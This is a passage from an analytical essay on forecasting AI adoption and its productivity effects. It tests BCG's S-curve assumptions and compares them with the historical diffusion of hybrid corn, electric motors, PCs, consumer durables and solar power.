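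BCG credits each year with the adoption reached by the end of that year. If firms adopt steadily through the year, average adoption is lower than the year-end figure, and using the average takes half a full-gain year off every path. The S-curve then gives 4.6 full-gain years and the straight line 5.0. Switching from year-end to average figures therefore changes the sum slightly more than switching from a straight line to an S-curve.

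The shapes differ much more in the early years. From 2027 to 2029, the S-curve adds 38% less output than the straight line, about £73 billion against £117 billion in BCG's most ambitious scenario. The punctuated path adds no output in those years.

Those years matter for British fiscal policy because the government has promised a surplus on its current budget in 2029–30. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)'s *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) forecasts that the government will meet that target with £15 billion to spare. The OBR also estimates that borrowing could be £50 billion lower if productivity growth is 0.5 percentage points above its forecast, and £40 billion higher if growth is 0.5 points below. By 2029, 30% of the decade's gain from AI has arrived on the line, 21% on the S-curve and none on the punctuated path. A finance minister who budgeted for the line and got either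 of the other paths would have less revenue than planned in the target year.

### Changing one input at a time

Few of BCG's inputs are firm, and the starting value is the least certain. Ruparel and colleagues report that 65% of firms in the official survey said they used no AI. The broader 35% figure, which BCG chose not to use, is probably the remainder, so it would include firms that were unsure. For the same survey wave, the Office for National Statistics' *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) reports that 26% of all businesses were using at least one AI technology.

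BCG's narrower measure, processing data with machine learning, had a higher value three months later. ONS found that 12% of firms with ten or more employees did this in June 2026. It also found that 35% of these firms used some form of AI, but only 10% of those users, or about 3.5% of the firms, used it extensively. Possible starting values therefore range from 3.5% to 35%, depending on what each question asks and which firms answer it.

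The table below changes one input and keeps the others at BCG's values. The last column compares the total extra output over the decade with BCG's, assuming, as BCG does, that the gain is proportional to the rise in adoption since 2026.

| Input changed | Midpoint | Rise in 2027 (points) | Rise 2027–2029 (points) | Adoption in 2036 | Extra output over the decade (BCG = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
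| None (BCG) | 2031.9 | 3.4 | 14.0 | 76% | 100 |
| Start 3.5% | 2034.1 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 62% | 71 |
| Start 12% | 2030.7 | 4.8 | 18.4 | 81% | 111 |
| Start 26% | 2028.3 | 8.0 | 25.8 | 87% | 116 |
| Start 35% | 2027.2 | 8.9 | 26.3 | 88% | 107 |
| Ceiling 50% | 2030.2 | 3.1 | 11.3 | 46% | 63 |
| Ceiling 100% | 2032.1 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 82% | 107 |
| k = 0.25 | 2035.3 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 49% | 54 |
| k = 0.85 | 2028.7 | 8.7 | 42.2 | 91% | 174 |

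The growth rate k has the largest effect on the early years. The two values in the table are the survey fit and the Bay Area assumption from Gupta and Kumar. Depending on which is used, adoption rises by 7 or 42 points over the first three years. The starting value has about as much effect as k on the first year, but less on the three years together. Lowering the ceiling to 50% reduces the first year's rise by only 0.3 points.

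The slope of the logistic curve, kA(1 − A/L), explains this ranking. At 8% adoption, the last factor is 0.91 with BCG's ceiling and 0.84 with a ceiling of 50%, so lowering the ceiling to 50% hardly changes the slope. Doubling k doubles the slope. Doubling the starting share nearly doubles it while adoption is low, but that effect weakens as adoption approaches the midpoint. The effect of k grows over time, because each year's larger step raises the base for the next one.

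Correcting BCG's calculation to start at 35% cuts the gain reached by 2036 by about a fifth but raises the extra output summed over the decade by 7%, because the gain comes earlier. The direction of the revision therefore depends on which figure the reader needs.

Before changing the adoption ceiling, a forecaster has to decide whether the total gain changes with it. In BCG's model it does, so cutting the ceiling to 50% cuts the 2036 gain by 45% and makes the early steps slightly smaller. A forecaster who starts from an outside total, such as CBO's 1% of output by 2036, holds that total fixed. The lower ceiling then brings the gain forward because adoption reaches its midpoint sooner, and 30% of the gain arrives in the first three years instead of 21%.

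Estimates of k based on the internet's spread are similar. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) fitted a logistic curve to China's internet uptake from 2001 to 2011 and got 0.38, though it applies this value to the growth of AI's capability rather than its adoption. Replacing BCG's 0.399 with 0.38 would lower projected adoption in 2036 from 76% to 74%. The speed of the internet's spread is therefore known fairly well, and most of the uncertainty about k is over whether AI will spread at that speed.

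In the OECD study behind BCG's method, Filippucci and colleagues projected the share of firms that will use AI in core business functions in 2034. They based their S-shaped paths on electricity for the slow case, computers and the internet for the middle case, and mobile phones for the fast case. Their results for Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany range from 30% to about 60%. BCG's curve is based on the internet, yet it reaches 64% in 2034, above the OECD's fast case. With BCG's starting share and ceiling, a k between about 0.20 and 0.38 would give results in the OECD's range. The two studies may start from different shares, which could explain part of the gap, but the comparison suggests that a k of 0.399 is near the top of a sensible range.

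### Common errors

Forecasters most often go wrong when the period ends before the curve reaches its ceiling. BCG's curve rises 68.2 points by 2036, out of 82.8 between the start and the ceiling. If a forecaster uses this curve to split a ten-year total into annual steps but divides each year's rise by 82.8 instead of 68.2, the steps will add up to only 82% of the total, and she won't notice the shortfall unless she adds them up. With k at 0.25, they would add up to only half of the total.

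BCG's published formula allows this mistake because it divides by a maximum adoption rate, and BCG doesn't specify whether that means the ceiling or the 2036 value. BCG puts the overstatement from booking the full gain every year at a factor of 2, which is consistent with dividing by the 2036 value. Dividing by the rise to the ceiling would give a factor of 2.4.

Rescaling is a mistake if the total is a long-run gain. The consultancy Oxford Economics expects generative AI to make the American economy about 3.5% more productive over the next decade and 4.5% more productive in the long run. A forecaster splitting the 3.5% into annual steps divides by the curve's rise within the decade, but one splitting the 4.5% divides by the curve's whole rise, so her steps should add up to less than 4.5 points when the decade ends. BCG's curve would deliver 3.7 of the 4.5 points by the tenth year, close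 to Oxford Economics' 3.5.

Confusing growth with level is harder to spot, because the same number can be used for both. The OBR thinks AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). BCG's most ambitious scenario is also 0.8 points, but as an average over the decade, while the OBR's figure is the size the annual boost could reach. If the OBR's boost rose evenly from zero to 0.8 points in the tenth year, productivity would end about 4.4% higher, compared with 8% in BCG's scenario.

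Statements about timing are ambiguous in the same way. Bloomberg adds that the OBR expects most of the effects in the second half of the decade. If "effects" means additions to growth, this rules out a straight line, which puts exactly half of the additions in that period. If it means extra output, it rules out very little, since even a straight line puts 73% of the extra output in the last five years. BCG's S-curve puts 56% of the additions to growth and 78% of the extra output in those years.

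The last common error is to set the ceiling at 100% because adoption is a share. With BCG's other inputs, this adds only 7% to the decade's output. But if the true ceiling is 50%, the forecast will be 36 points too high in 2036, and the forecaster will have had little chance to notice early on because the two curves differ by only 1.3 points in 2028. Gupta and Kumar at least base their ceilings, 92% in the Bay Area and 78% in New York, on how much of each region's work AI agents could do.

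*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single fixed ceiling is too low for a technology that keeps gaining abilities, and adds up three S-curves instead, the last of them for systems in which several AI agents work together. Each curve needs its own ceiling, growth rate and midpoint, so the forecaster has to justify nine numbers instead of three. The later curves contribute almost nothing at first, so early adoption data can't test them. Those data may not determine even one ceiling, but a forecaster can partly address this by computing the steps for a low ceiling and a high one and publishing both.

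## Choosing a past technology to compare with

BCG and Arnon both based their timing of AI adoption on older technologies. An older technology's curve is a good guide only if whatever set the pace of its adoption also sets the pace of AI adoption. Choosing a comparison technology therefore starts with understanding why adoption follows an S-curve.

### Why adoption often follows an S

People may learn from earlier adopters. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, built a forecasting model on this idea and tested it on eleven consumer durables. In the Bass model, the rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so is

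p + q × A/L

Here A/L is the share of eventual adopters who already use the product. The coefficient of innovation, p, stands for influences from outside the group, such as advertising, and the coefficient of imitation, q, stands for the influence of existing users. Multiplying this rate by the people still to adopt gives the slope of the curve:

slope = (p + q × A/L) × (L − A)

If p is zero, this is the logistic curve with growth rate q. If q is zero, nobody imitates anyone, and the curve is steepest on the first day and then flattens, so it is not S-shaped. With p at 0.03 and q at 0.38, adoption grows fastest after about six years, when 46% of eventual adopters have joined, and reaches 81% of its ceiling after ten. *Diffusion of New Products*, a later review, reports that the Bass pattern has repeated across many products and countries.

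Adoption can also follow an S-curve when firms don't learn from each other. Suppose the monthly gain per worker from an AI tool varies across firms in a bell curve, with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $30, and each firm buys once the monthly price per worker falls below its gain. If the price starts at $160 and falls by $10 a year, the share of firms that have bought rises from 2% to 5%, 9%, 16%, 25%, 37% and then 50%. The S-curve comes from combining the bell curve of gains with a steady fall in price. If the price instead fell from $130 to $100 in a single year, adoption would jump from 16% to 50%.

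Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, examined what each explanation of adoption implies about the shape of the curve when people differ in almost any way. He found that falling costs imply very little, because the curve depends on how the gains from adopting vary across people and how the price changes, and either can take nearly any form. Explanations based on learning and imitation, of which he compared three versions, restrict the shape more.

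| Explanation | When a person adopts | What the curve can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion | After hearing of it from a user or an outside source | Cannot accelerate once half the population has adopted |
| Social influence | When enough other people have adopted | From the start, either slows or grows faster than exponentially; can accelerate past half |
| Social learning | After seeing enough good results among users | Slows at the very start, then may accelerate, even past half |
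| Falling costs | When the price falls below the person's gain | Almost any rising path |

Social influence can also halt adoption early. In one of Young's examples, people's thresholds spread widely around 50%, and adoption levels off at 50% even though many of the rest would join if more people had. In another, thresholds cluster around 10%, and adoption takes off. Under social learning, growth slows at first because the few early users produce little evidence for others. Young notes an exception for evidence that arrives in bunches, such as a farmer's results, which come once per harvest.

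These differences are hard to see in a plotted curve. Young draws two S-curves that look almost the same, one from a Bass model and one from an equation that no contagion model can produce. They differ clearly only in the ratio of new adoption to the product of users and non-users, and calculating that ratio takes good data. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, also conclude that the typical curve could come from either learning or differences between adopters. Evidence beyond the curve can help. Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2003), in *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion*, found that q is higher relative to p for products with competing technical standards. That fits contagion, because buyers who fear choosing the losing standard have a reason to watch what others buy.

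How well the PC's adoption curve predicts AI's depends on why people adopted the PC. If office workers took it up mainly by watching colleagues, the curve applies to AI as long as people learn about AI at a similar speed. If they took it up mainly because computers became cheaper and better, AI would have to improve and fall in price at a similar pace to follow the same curve.

### Hybrid corn, state by state

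The model study of diffusion is *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), which tracks the spread of seed produced by crossing specially bred parent lines. Agronomists credited hybrid corn with yields some 15–20% higher than those of older varieties. Griliches collected the yearly share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed and fitted a separate logistic curve to each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts.

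For each area, he tried different ceilings until the data points fell close to a straight line on logistic graph paper, which plots the log-odds, ln(A/(L − A)). A logistic curve appears as a straight line on this paper. He then fitted a line to the years when adoption was between 5% and 95% of the ceiling. This gave each area a start date (when adoption reached 10% of the ceiling), a growth rate k and a ceiling. The last column below is calculated from k.

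| State | Start | k | Ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Nebraska | 1939 | 0.62 | 97% | 7.1 |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% | 8.0 |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 |
| North Carolina | 1945 | 0.35 | 80% | 12.6 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

Griliches explained the three numbers separately. The start date depended mainly on suppliers. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each region's climate, and seed companies first entered the areas with the most corn per acre of farmland. Georgia's farmers could not have adopted hybrid corn in 1936 because nobody yet sold a hybrid that suited them.

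Hybrid corn spread faster where farmers stood to gain more. Corn acreage per farm and the yield before hybrids accounted for about two thirds of the differences in speed between states. Across districts, adoption rose about 60% faster where the yield gain was twice as large. The same two measures accounted for 71% of the differences in adoption ceilings between states.

Separating the start date from the growth rate k is useful for AI. Anyone with a browser can use a general chatbot, but a tool that handles a hospital's billing has to fit that hospital's records and rules, much as a hybrid had to fit Georgia's soil. This is why Griliches called hybrid corn an invention of "a method of inventing". An industry with little AI use may lack a suitable product. Forecasters would then need to predict its start date, and a k from an industry with good products would apply only after that date.

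The size of the area also changes the curve. Illinois had a growth rate (k) of 0.79, but seven of the nine Illinois districts Griliches fitted had a higher one, up to 1.18. Combining areas that start at different times makes adoption take longer. Sutch (2011) reports in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption* that hybrids covered 0.1% of American corn acreage in 1933, about 70% in the mid-1940s and 96.3% in 1960. National adoption took more than two decades, while Iowa went from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. A forecaster who applies a national curve to one industry will probably predict adoption that is too slow, and one who applies a leading firm's or region's curve to the whole economy will predict adoption that is too fast.

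Sutch disputes the account of why farmers switched. He argues that in 1936 hybrids had no clear economic advantage in a normal year, and that early adopters were responding to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose secretary, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company. The drought that year showed that one hybrid variety survived dry weather much better. Sales rose in 1937 and 1938, and seed companies used the revenue to develop varieties that also did better in good years. If Sutch is right, bad weather helped determine the timing of one of the best-known S-curves in economics. The logistic curve fits the Iowa data closely whether or not he is right, so a good fit does not show that the same timing would recur without a drought.

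### Electric motors and a productivity gain forty years late

The most cited comparison for output is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David used it to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his New York generating station in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity growth rose sharply only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. David found that the spread of motors statistically accounted for about half of that rise.

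Factory buildings delayed much of the gain from electric power. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners built several floors and packed machines close to the engine. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved some fuel but left the layout unchanged. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then spread work over a single floor in the order the product needed. Few owners would tear down a working plant to do this, so much of the gain came only when new factories were built.

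Those who expect AI to take a long time to affect output rely on this history. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the factory that swapped one engine for another. But software is much easier to replace than a building, which is a reason to expect a shorter delay. Employment contracts, regulation and management habits are harder to change than software but easier than a building.

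### Computers, the internet and other countries

The PC is the closest comparison to AI in the kind of work it affects. Autor, Katz and Krueger report in *Computing Inequality* (1998) that about 25% of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, 37% in 1989 and 47% in 1993. Their data come from the Current Population Survey, a government household survey that Arnon also uses. These figures imply that a little over 40% of workers used a computer at work in 1991, ten years after the IBM PC came out, which is within the 40–50% that Arnon finds for all four of his technologies.

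Bick, Blandin and Deming modelled their AI survey on the government's questions about PCs and the internet to allow this comparison. They concluded that generative AI's early spread at work was broadly similar to the PC's in the early 1980s. Use at work and at home combined spread faster. Nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's launch, about twice the internet's share after two years, counting from 1995.

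Adoption of generative AI at work no longer resembles that of the PC. By mid-2026, three and a half years after launch, 39% of workers used generative AI weekly, a share the PC took about nine years to reach. The AI question is also stricter, because a worker who used a computer only once a month could answer yes to the government's question. Unless use falls back, AI will pass Arnon's 40–50% range well before its tenth year, at least when measured by users.

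Economists who study many countries count from a technology's invention. Comin and Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags. That trend is a reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri found that the gap between rich and poor countries in adoption dates has narrowed over two centuries, while the gap in how intensively they eventually use a technology has widened. They attribute about 80% of the growing income gap since 1820 to these two changes. Even if AI launched everywhere at about the same time, its effect on output could still differ between countries.

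### Which year is year zero

To compare the adoption of two technologies, a forecaster needs a starting date for each. Arnon dates the launch of the PC to 1981, the internet to 1995 (Netscape), cloud computing to 2006 (Amazon S3), the smartphone to 2007 (the iPhone) and generative AI to 2022. He then extracts the pattern the four older curves share and extends it to 35 years after launch. On his assumptions, firms will have almost fully built generative AI into production within about fifteen years.

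Each technology's adoption could be counted from a different date. Hybrid corn first went on sale in 1925, and counting from then, Iowa took 15 years to reach 90%. Counting from the date when 10% of Iowa's corn was hybrid, as Griliches did, it took about four. The PC's start date of 1981 is doubtful because the government survey asked about computers of any kind, including terminals connected to mainframes. Some of the 25% who used a computer in 1984 were already doing so before 1981, so PC adoption looks faster in its first years than it was.

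The table shows how these choices change a forecast of AI adoption. Each row shifts a historical series forward in time to match AI either at launch or at a level AI has already reached. For the PC, that level is 39%, the share of workers who use AI. For electric motors, it is 5%. The share of work hours in which people use AI passed that level in about 2025.

| Comparison | What it measures | Lined up with AI by | AI reaches about half |
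|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Workers who use it | Launch: IBM PC, 1981 = 2022 | 47% in 2034 |
| PC | Workers who use it | Launch: Apple II, 1977 = 2022 | 47% in 2038 |
| PC | Workers who use it | Level: 39% in 1990 = 2026 | 47% in 2029 |
| Electric motors | Share of factory power | Launch: Edison's station, 1882 = 2022 | 50% in about 2060 |
| Electric motors | Share of factory power | Level: 5% in 1899 = 2025 | 50% in about 2046 |

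The dates range from 2029 to 2060, and only the two rows matched by level use data on AI's progress. Changing the PC's year zero by four years moves the whole path by four years. Dating AI from 2020, when OpenAI first sold access to its GPT-3 model, would make both PC paths matched by launch two years earlier.

Once adoption was under way, the PC and the electric motor spread at nearly the same rate. Computer use at work rose by about 2.4 percentage points a year from 1984 to 1993, and the motors' share of factory power rose by about 2.1 points a year from 1899 to 1920. Their early years were very different. The PC reached a quarter of workers three years after the year its adoption is counted from, while the motor's share was still below 5% after seventeen. A forecaster who picks the PC over electricity is therefore mainly assuming that AI's early phase will be short.

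AI already has too many users to follow a slow start like the motor's, so the row that dates electricity from 1882 is wrong if it refers to users. That row is also too slow for hours of use, since it would not put AI at 5% until 2039. Matching by level avoids this problem, but it assumes that two technologies at the same level will grow at the same rate from then on, and AI reached 39% much faster than the PC did.

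### Users or depth of use

The PC rows show how many people use the technology, and the motor rows show how much of the work it does. Both could be right about AI, since nearly half of workers might use it by 2029 while it is involved in only about a tenth of working hours.

Choosing the PC or the electric motor as the comparison makes a large difference to a productivity forecast. Suppose that complete use of AI would raise TFP by 3%, and that the gain is proportional to the adoption share. If AI follows the PC's path, dated from 1981, adoption is 47% in 2034 and TFP is 1.4% higher. If it follows the motor's path, matched at 5% adoption in 2025 and estimated with a logistic curve through the motor's two known points (k of about 0.14), adoption is 16% in 2034 and TFP is 0.5% higher. Neither calculation includes the extra delay David describes before factories reorganised.

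Few historical records measure depth of use. Surveys asked workers whether they used a computer long before anyone measured the share of their hours or tasks that involved one. Forecasters therefore have good data on how many people used the PC and the internet, but for depth they turn to much older technologies, for which censuses recorded horsepower or acreage.

Forecasters can avoid relying on a single past technology by using many. *New Models from Old* describes a statistical method for forecasting sales of a new durable product from those of a varied set of earlier ones. The forecaster estimates the Bass parameters for each past product and how widely they vary across products, then starts the new forecast from that distribution. As data on the new product arrive, they gradually outweigh the data on the earlier ones. For AI, this method would replace BCG's single k with a range wide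 enough to include the values for both Iowa's corn and the factory motor.

### Objections to borrowing a curve

Forecasters compare AI with technologies that succeeded and leave out failures such as 3D television. Arnon's four comparisons all became ordinary office equipment, but someone choosing comparisons in 1981 would not have known which products would succeed. Griliches's data have the same problem on a small scale. He used 132 of 249 crop districts and left out those without suitable data, including districts that grew negligible amounts of corn, where hybrids probably had the least to offer.

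AI has arguably passed the stage at which most products fail, since 39% of workers use it, but they may keep using it for only a small share of their hours. A list of famous successes would leave out any earlier technology that spread widely but was used only lightly. A better sample would include every technology that a quarter of workers took up within its first five years, whatever happened afterwards. Until somebody assembles one, a forecaster can adjust her estimate for the missing cases. If she puts a one-in-five chance on use staying at 6% of hours, and otherwise expects 50%, her average is 41%, and she should report the two outcomes as well as the average.

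It is also hard to borrow a ceiling from a past technology. *The Bass Model*, a teaching text on the method, defines L as the number of customers who will eventually adopt, which nobody knows at launch. Griliches had nearly complete curves for Iowa, but he estimated ceilings for the South while adoption was still under way, and he suspected that some of them had shifted. The national share was 96.3% in 1960, so states could hardly have stayed at 53% or 60% unless they grew very little corn. Ceilings fitted from early data are also biased.

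His regressions suggest estimating the ceiling from costs and gains instead. Acemoglu and Arnon do this when they estimate that firms will automate 23% of exposed tasks. The approach is far from exact, since farm size and yields accounted for 71% of the differences in ceilings between states but only 39% of those between districts, even with a measure of farm capital added. But people can check the reasoning behind the number, whereas a ceiling copied from the internet assumes that AI is useful to the same share of firms as the internet.

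The strongest objection to borrowing a past technology's adoption curve is that AI keeps improving while it spreads. An old curve describes people taking up a particular product, and AI in 2030 will be a different product from AI in 2026. The usual reply is that the older technologies improved too. Sutch reports field trials that compared 41 corn hybrids introduced between 1934 and 1989 by planting them side by side. Yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels per acre for each year of introduction. The historical curves already include such improvement, so a forecaster who borrows one assumes that AI will improve at a comparable rate relative to its cost.

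Griliches (1998), in the introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, recalled that he was "not entirely happy" with a curve driven by time alone and had explored a model driven by rising quality and falling prices. In his dissertation he had tried to explain year-to-year changes in hybrid corn adoption in Kansas by the price of corn, the price of seed and the yield advantage of hybrids, but the upward trend was so strong that it left nothing for them to explain. This was probably because hybrid seed returned 300% to 1,000% on its extra cost, so ordinary changes in price made no difference. Where the gain is closer to the cost, as it may be for many uses of AI, a better model or a lower price could bring in a large group of firms at once, and a curve from the 1980s would not predict it.

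Griliches thought the method could work for tractors, corn pickers and fertilizer, and Griliches (1960) showed that several farm machines had followed a similar S-shaped curve. But he warned in 1957 against transferring "the particular numerical results" to other technologies, as BCG does when it borrows a growth rate. On Griliches's evidence, a forecaster who borrows a growth rate should also show that the typical user gains about as much as with the older technology, because the size of that gain best explained why Iowa's farmers switched in about four years and North Carolina's took more than twelve.

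## Adoption that stalls or jumps, and the case for expecting it with AI

Some technologies have gone for years with few users and then spread quickly. A smooth curve based on the adoption of PCs or hybrid corn would miss both the delay and the rapid spread that followed. Whether AI could spread this way depends on what makes people wait and on whether they all stop waiting at about the same time.

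### Why people switch together

In *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion*, Loch and Huberman trace the wait to users' dependence on one another. A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a technology's value to each user is its own performance plus a bonus of up to 10 points, in proportion to the share of people who use it. While everyone uses the old technology, anyone who switches alone gives up the whole bonus, so the new one has to perform 10 points better before a lone switch pays. If a share x of people already use the new technology, the lead it needs is only

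10 × (1 − 2x)

If the new technology starts 4 points behind and gains 2 points a year, it draws level in year 2, but the rest will switch then only if half of people already use it. The share needed falls to 20% by year 5 and to zero by year 7. People judge performance imperfectly, so a few will always try the new technology early. If one person in five does, almost everyone else switches in year 5, three years after it drew level, although nothing unusual happens to either technology that year.

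When little holds people back, they can also adopt a new technology before it performs as well as the old one. In a firm with three partners, two enthusiasts are enough to get the third to adopt in year 1, while the new technology is still 2 points worse than the old one.

How far this applies to AI depends on the tool. A chatbot that drafts letters is worth about as much to an accountant whether or not her colleagues use one, but an agent that settles invoices with other firms' agents is worth little until those firms have agents too.

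Even strong dependence on other users doesn't guarantee a jump. In *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, Cabral models people who would pay different amounts for a technology whose cost falls steadily. He proves that adoption jumps only if the part of the benefit that depends on other users is large enough, or if people are similar enough. In his example, willingness to pay averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1. Adoption is smooth when a quarter of the potential benefit depends on other users and jumps when half of it does. With half, his formula implies that adoption rises gradually to about 10% of people and then jumps to about 92%. If the standard deviation is 2, adoption is smooth even with half.

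Cabral doesn't expect a vertical jump in practice. People respond to the number of users they saw some time ago, so adoption climbs gradually, in an S-curve. He therefore suggests also looking at average use per adopter. If the keenest people adopt first and nobody depends on anyone else, average use falls as less keen people join. If people depend heavily on one another, it rises at first. The number of fax machines in the United States shot up around 1987, and pages per machine rose and then fell, which fits a jump. But each early machine probably served more people, so use per person may never have fallen, which would fit ordinary word of mouth among people who depend on each other.

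The Real-Time Population Survey allows a rough version of this test for AI. Dividing the share of work hours that involve AI by the share of workers who use it gives an average of about 14.5% of work hours per user in late 2024 and 16% in mid-2026. Average use rose slightly even as less eager workers joined. Better tools could also explain the rise, and Cabral's model assumes that the tool stays the same.

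### An old technology in a new use

Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, gives a different reason for sudden spread. He argues that the critical event is usually the application of an existing technology to a new field, which he calls speciation. Buyers in the new field want different things and may have more money to spend, so the technology takes on a new form there. That form may then spread to other fields and replace the technologies already used there. Levinthal traces this pattern in wireless communication, from Hertz's laboratory experiments to the mobile telephone.

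Hydraulic fracturing has a similar history. McGrath and Thomas (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, note that the oil and gas industry had used it since the mid-1940s, decades before its combination with horizontal drilling helped set off the shale gas boom. A curve fitted to the first fifty years of fracturing would have been of little use for predicting the boom. On this account, each field has its own start date, as each state did in Griliches's study of hybrid corn.

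### Adding up several S-curves

If a technology enters new uses one after another, its total adoption is a sum of S-curves, with a rise for each use and a slower stretch between them. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* gives a worked specification. It scores how far a firm has transformed its work with AI, from 0 to 10, and divides the climb into three waves. Machine learning and routine process automation have a ceiling of 4.0 and a midpoint at month 18. Generative and agentic AI have a ceiling of 3.5 and a midpoint at month 36, and autonomous systems of many agents have a ceiling of 2.5 and a midpoint at month 60. The monthly growth rates are 0.38, 0.42 and 0.32. Adding the three curves gives these scores:

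| Month | Score | Rise over previous six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 18 | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| 24 | 3.65 | 1.65 |
| 30 | 4.22 | 0.57 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 1.53 |
| 42 | 7.25 | 1.50 |
| 48 | 7.53 | 0.28 |
| 54 | 7.82 | 0.29 |
| 60 | 8.75 | 0.93 |
| 66 | 9.68 | 0.93 |
| 72 | 9.95 | 0.27 |

Progress almost stops between months 42 and 54 and then more than triples in speed. A forecaster who fitted a single logistic curve at month 48 would probably put the ceiling near 7.5 and miss the last quarter of the rise.

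The pauses nearly disappear in yearly data. From the second year on, the annual rises are 3.3, 2.1, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.2, which look like one S-curve with a long tail. The pauses also depend on how far apart the waves are. If the generative wave's midpoint came 6 months after the first wave's instead of 18, the two would merge into one steep climb.

Dean Barr, who devised the index, links the later waves to AI progress, so better models raise the waves' ceilings and bring their midpoints forward. He applied the framework to 14 public companies, too few to test the timing of any wave. The waves also describe a single firm's programme. Firms start in different years, so across an economy one firm's pause would overlap with another's growth in adoption.

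### Take-offs and dips in consumer products

Marketing researchers have better records of uneven growth because they can follow many products from launch. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, found that successful new household durables usually had a distinct take-off year, in which sales rose by more than 400% on average. Across 16 categories launched after the Second World War, take-off came an average of six years after launch, when the price had fallen to 63% of its original level and only 1.7% of the market had bought the product. Categories launched before the war took an average of 18 years. Many products took off near a price of $1,000, $500 or $100.

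The managers interviewed tended to forecast linear growth, and many did not know that take-offs happened. Researchers often fitted diffusion curves only to data from the take-off onward, so a growth rate borrowed from those studies leaves out the years before take-off.

A fivefold rise in sales looks much smaller on an adoption curve. If 1.7% of households own a product and 0.5% buy it each year, a fivefold rise means 2.5% buy it the next year, bringing ownership to 4.2%. The curve bends sharply upward but doesn't jump. Golder and Tellis could predict a take-off a year ahead from price and market penetration, with an expected error of 1.2 years. Prices may therefore help forecasters date a jump in AI adoption while the adoption curve is still flat.

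Sales can also slump after take-off. *Riding the Saddle* (Goldenberg, Libai and Muller, 2002) attributed these slumps to weak communication between early buyers and the mainstream. Enthusiasts buy first and tell each other, but mainstream buyers pay little attention to them and wait for people like themselves to buy. In simulated markets of individual buyers, more than half of the products had a slump when the two groups hardly communicated, but fewer than 5% did when the groups communicated with each other almost as much as they did internally. A follow-up, *Blazing Saddles* (Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues, 2006), examined seven real product categories and found a clear slump in all of them except mobile phones. The two-group model clearly explained four of the six slumps.

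Chandrasekaran and Tellis, in *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, tested rival explanations for sales slumps using data on ten products in 19 countries. They found slumps in 148 combinations of product and country. The average slump began nine years after take-off, when 30% of the market had adopted the product. It lasted eight years and cut sales by 29% at its lowest point. For kitchen and laundry appliances, recessions and new product generations explained the timing. German dishwasher sales, for instance, peaked in 1973 and fell in the recession of 1974. For information and entertainment products, the gap between early and mainstream buyers mattered, and so did technological change, which can lead buyers to wait for the next version.

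When sales of a durable product fall 29%, the number of owners still grows, but more slowly. AI users can cancel a subscription or stop using it, so a slump in AI could lower the adoption share itself. A pause now, with 39% of American workers using generative AI each week, would not be unusual compared with earlier information products and would be weak evidence that AI had reached its ceiling. Chandrasekaran and Tellis warn that managers who mistake a slump for a permanent decline cut capacity and then miss the recovery.

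### Solar power and the forecasters' straight line

Solar power shows that a straight-line forecast can be wrong even when adoption doesn't jump. In its annual *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected from 2002 to 2010 that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015, but the world added 50, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from the campaign group Greenpeace.

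The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has charted the IEA's solar projections against actual installations for several years. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency's main scenario held annual installations roughly constant at the latest actual figure. The next year's outlook started from a higher figure and was flat again. In 2018, after years of flat projections, the agency projected that annual demand would steadily decline until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

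If annual additions are constant, total capacity grows linearly. If additions actually grow by 30% a year, a forecast that holds them constant underestimates annual additions by a factor of 3.7 after five years and nearly 14 after ten. Raising the forecast's starting point every year corrects past errors, but the forecast still assumes that additions won't grow.

The IEA says these scenarios assess current policy and are not forecasts, Unearthed reports. That is a fair defence, but a planner who uses such a scenario as a forecast still gets its flat line. A study of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate while those for solar fell far short. Some of the later corrections followed a shock. In 2022 the IEA's forecast of growth in all renewables was 76% higher than in 2020, according to Carbon Brief's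 *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, and the agency attributed its record revision to the energy crisis and the policies that followed.

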